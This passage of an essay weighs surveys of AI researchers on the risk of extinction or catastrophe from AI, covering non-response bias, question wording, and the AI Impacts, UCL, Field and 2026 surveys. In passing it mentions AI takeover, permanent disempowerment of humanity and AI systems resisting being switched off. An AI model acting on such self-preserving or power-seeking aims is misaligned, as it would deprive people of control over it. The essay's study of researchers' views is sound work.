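The formula reduces the worried group to the size it would have had if both groups had responded at the same rate. The table applies it to a survey like the 2023 one, with 40% of respondents worried and a response rate of 15%. The last two columns show what each value of *k* implies about people's behaviour.

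| *k* | True worried share | Response rate of the worried | Response rate of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| 6 | 10% | 60% | 10% |

If we assume nothing about the 85% who did not answer, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Even 6% would be a small minority rather than an "infinitesimal" one.

After AI Impacts released the 2023 results, readers argued online about how large *k* could be. One critic noted that several medical journals ask for response rates of at least 60%, and thought it likely that unworried researchers had not opened the survey. A computer science professor sympathetic to concerns about AI risk had also told the critic that the results did not match colleagues' views. The critic suggested inviting fewer people and paying each more. A defender of the survey replied that even *k* = 2 would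 be surprising when the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest demographic differences in response, such as that between academia and industry, were about 1.5 to one, and the defender took that as a guide to the likely bias. On that view, a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

The defender has the better argument about the size of *k*. For *k* to be 3, a third of the worried researchers must have answered an unsolicited email that did not mention their worry, while only a ninth of the others did. The critic is right that nobody has measured *k*, and Grace accepts that AI Impacts could do more, such as paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. The professor's impression is a poor substitute for a measurement, because a professor's colleagues aren't a random sample either.

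Of those who responded, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If such people were just 1.4 times as likely as others to respond, they would be a minority of the researchers invited, so the surveys can't establish that most researchers meet even that threshold. Only a much larger bias would bring the share who gave at least a 10% chance down to one in ten. Those people would have to be about 5.5 times as likely as others to respond, going by the question with the lowest result, and over 9 times as likely, going by the control version. The ratio is probably no more than 2, and in that case at least a fifth of the researchers on the 2023 mailing list put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

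## What does a 5% answer mean, and do other surveys agree?

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that the questions pushed people towards alarming answers and that people wrote 5% without meaning it. Either problem would make the results misleading, even if the sample were perfectly representative.

### Objections to the questions

Part of Thomas Dietterich's complaint about a "doomer" perspective was that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day. He told Scientific American that not every AI researcher takes this for granted, and he is right. In the survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, while 24% disagreed.

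Assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist can inflate an answer. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance that it will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. She will answer 10%, although she puts the overall risk from it at only 5%. However, only the overall-impact question asked respondents to assume that it will exist. On the other three, anyone who thinks high-level machine intelligence is impossible could answer 0%. In 2023 the overall-impact question had the lowest share of people answering 10% or more. The questions differ in other ways too, but nothing in these results suggests that the assumption raised the numbers.

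Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions mentioned human extinction without naming a mechanism or making clear what the AI could do and when. This vagueness would be a serious defect in a risk assessment, but it is partly useful for counting worried researchers, because a question about one mechanism, such as an engineered virus, would miss those who fear a different one. However, it also lets each respondent imagine a different catastrophe, so two people who both answer 10% may disagree about what could happen.

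The wording of a question can change the answers. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap is probably a framing effect. Answers to the extinction questions varied less. The share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more differed by only ten percentage points between the highest and lowest versions. Those versions are very similar, though, and a very different question might have moved the share further.

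Dietterich also doubts that most respondents "are performing a careful risk analysis". Katja Grace largely concedes this in the AI Impacts FAQ, where she calls the numbers rough estimates. She argues that they are still informative because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That answer is good enough for assessing LeCun's claim, which is about what researchers believe, not whether they have good reasons for believing it.

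Funding from effective altruists raises a concern about who sets the agenda. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, told Scientific American that some people in AI dislike its focus on existential risk, which they think crowds out other issues. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI doom, and that beliefs at AI Impacts are "more all over the place than people think". O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk asked for a probability of extinction in a way that left no room for other concerns. That objection goes too far, because AI Impacts also asked about everyday harms such as misinformation, and half of the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction. Still, people who study existential risk will tend to ask about it, so it helps to check how researchers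 answer questions written by someone with other interests.

### What respondents mean by 5%

Journalists have sometimes misreported the median. IFLScience called the 5% a "mean prediction", but the mean was much higher. Katja Grace correctly wrote in TIME that a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance.

A worse misreading is that a median of 5% means 5% of researchers expect extinction and the other 95% do not. If every respondent answered exactly 5%, the median would be 5% and nobody would expect extinction. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts every person's answer to the 2022 overall-impact question in order, so readers can see the extremes as well as the middle.

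It is harder to know whether people who write 5% mean it. Most people have little practice with small probabilities, and may write 5% for something they consider almost impossible. Grace's FAQ discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) that asked people for answers in the form "1 in X". It also gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The resulting estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than the usual ones. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

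Grace doubts that her respondents made this mistake. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny chance. If the high answers were mistakes, people who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower ones, but their answers were similar or somewhat higher. As far as Grace knows, the effect has appeared only once.

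Her point about whole numbers is less convincing than it looks, because it would apply to a limited number of answers. Many people do round to multiples of five, and 5% is a natural way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". But on the overall-impact question in 2023, only about a fifth of respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%. Even if all of them meant practically zero, 38% of respondents still gave 10% or more.

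The "1 in X" format might have lowered the higher answers as well. But the lightning example may pull people towards tiny numbers, in which case the ordinary answers could be closer to what they believe. AI Impacts could test the format's effect by using it for a random half of its next respondents.

Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. The questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those other risks. Headlines about a 5% risk of extinction may therefore be exaggerated. This supports LeCun's claim only a little. A researcher who expects humanity to survive but permanently lose power might not believe in "AI extinction scenarios", but she would hardly agree with someone who calls an AI takeover science fiction.

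### What researchers name when they can name anything

A paper from a team at University College London (UCL) criticises the attention that existential risk gets. In summer 2024 the team asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for a single answer, and put 3.4% of the answers under existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs.

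O'Donovan and colleagues found their respondents through arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. They identified 165,226 people who had written papers in four AI categories since 2020 and emailed a random sample of 99,516. They sent two reminders and offered no payment. Of the people invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) called the survey the largest of AI researchers to date.

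Grace criticizes the UCL survey in her AI Impacts FAQ. She puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own survey, and says the UCL team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. She also says that the team's choice of population was not transparent and that it reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

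Grace's comparison of response rates is a little unfair, because her 15% includes people who left partway through, while the 4% excludes even some who finished. Counting everyone who reached the end gives about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. The exclusions also seem reasonable, since the UCL team kept only finished surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. The team explains clearly in its 2026 paper how it found people. But the criticism about non-response is sound. The UCL team concedes that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative, and it did much less than AI Impacts to attract the others.

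In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers, presents the 3% as a corrective to media hype. Karanam adds that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human aims. The team put 4.0% of answers under alignment and control, and another 1.0% under disempowerment. An answer could fall into several categories, so the three together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of respondents. Including two vaguer categories, for advanced AI and for safety in general, would raise the maximum to 12%. One answer under safety was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which could easily have come from someone who fears a catastrophe.

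Even 12% would be a small minority. But the UCL question measures which worry comes first, so it gives low figures even for very common worries. Only 8.8% of respondents named misinformation, although 86% of AI Impacts' respondents had rated it a substantial or extreme concern a few months earlier. The 8.8% is therefore not a reliable count of AI researchers who worry about misinformation, and the 3.4% is no more reliable as a count of those who fear extinction.

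A researcher may be almost certain that AI will fill the next election with fake videos, and also think there is a 5% chance that AI will someday end humanity. If asked what worries her most, she could reasonably name the videos, because they are close and likely, and she may have some idea what to do about them.

People don't usually rank worries by multiplying deaths by probabilities, so respondents could seriously believe in a 5% chance of catastrophe and still name another worry first. In the same way, a homeowner may insure her house against fire but mention the damp when someone asks what worries her most about it. A sceptic could object that a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, so anyone who really believed in it would name it first. The objection has some force, because many respondents probably hadn't thought about their number for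 long, but the open answers alone don't show that the 5% was never a serious belief.

The two surveys therefore conflict less than their headlines do. If about 40% of researchers give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, the UCL result implies that roughly one in twelve of those people would name existential risk first. That proportion is low but believable, especially since AI Impacts' respondents were more concerned about several other harms.

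Other UCL results support LeCun more directly. Only 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks. Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source, as LeCun does. But people who approve of AI overall can still worry seriously about it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

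### Do researchers worry more when they know more about AI safety?

LeCun and his critics each tend to think the other side hasn't understood something. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested one version of this idea by asking 111 people how well they knew certain AI safety terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about risk. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

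Only 21% knew that term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity with the term would account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The difference was starker for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew this term, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

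Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But it is at least as plausible that the worry comes first, and leads people to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. Someone may also have considered whether an AI would resist being switched off, and rejected the idea, without learning the term for it.

In a small experiment within the survey, participants read one of four texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. This counts somewhat against the idea that information alone produces worry, although people learn much less from five minutes of reading than from studying a subject, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

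Recruitment is another problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. There were only about ten of them, but they knew the terms and strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. The correlation is so weak that they could have produced much of it on their own.

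The responses to the statements themselves are more useful for judging the minority claim. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. These people think the danger deserves attention but that others exaggerate it, so either side could count them as supporters. Respondents from industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated, which fits LeCun's remark about the people who build AI, but there were only about 18 of them.

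### Surveys from 2026

Surveys of people who work on AI risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security, and their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 25%, five times the usual AI Impacts figure. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, and had asked them to read memos by its leading figures before polling them. The result is very weak evidence about AI researchers in general, but it shows how far a selected group can differ from them. It is also some evidence that such people did not dominate the AI Impacts surveys, because the median there would otherwise have been much higher.

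In June the University of Queensland announced in *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that 272 experts saw AI as a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. These experts were also a selected group. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes the study, people could qualify through two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI lab, a safety organisation or a policy think tank. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, and the top level, "catastrophic", began at a financial loss of $100 billion. Humanity would easily survive a loss of that size, so the study's "catastrophic" ratings can't be compared with answers about extinction.

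By November AI Impacts had released the results of its 2024 survey, so its 2023 answers are no longer the newest. The new paper's title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, gives no sign that the field had become calmer. Even the 2024 answers are about two years old, and they predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the public warnings of September 2026, either of which could have changed many researchers' minds.
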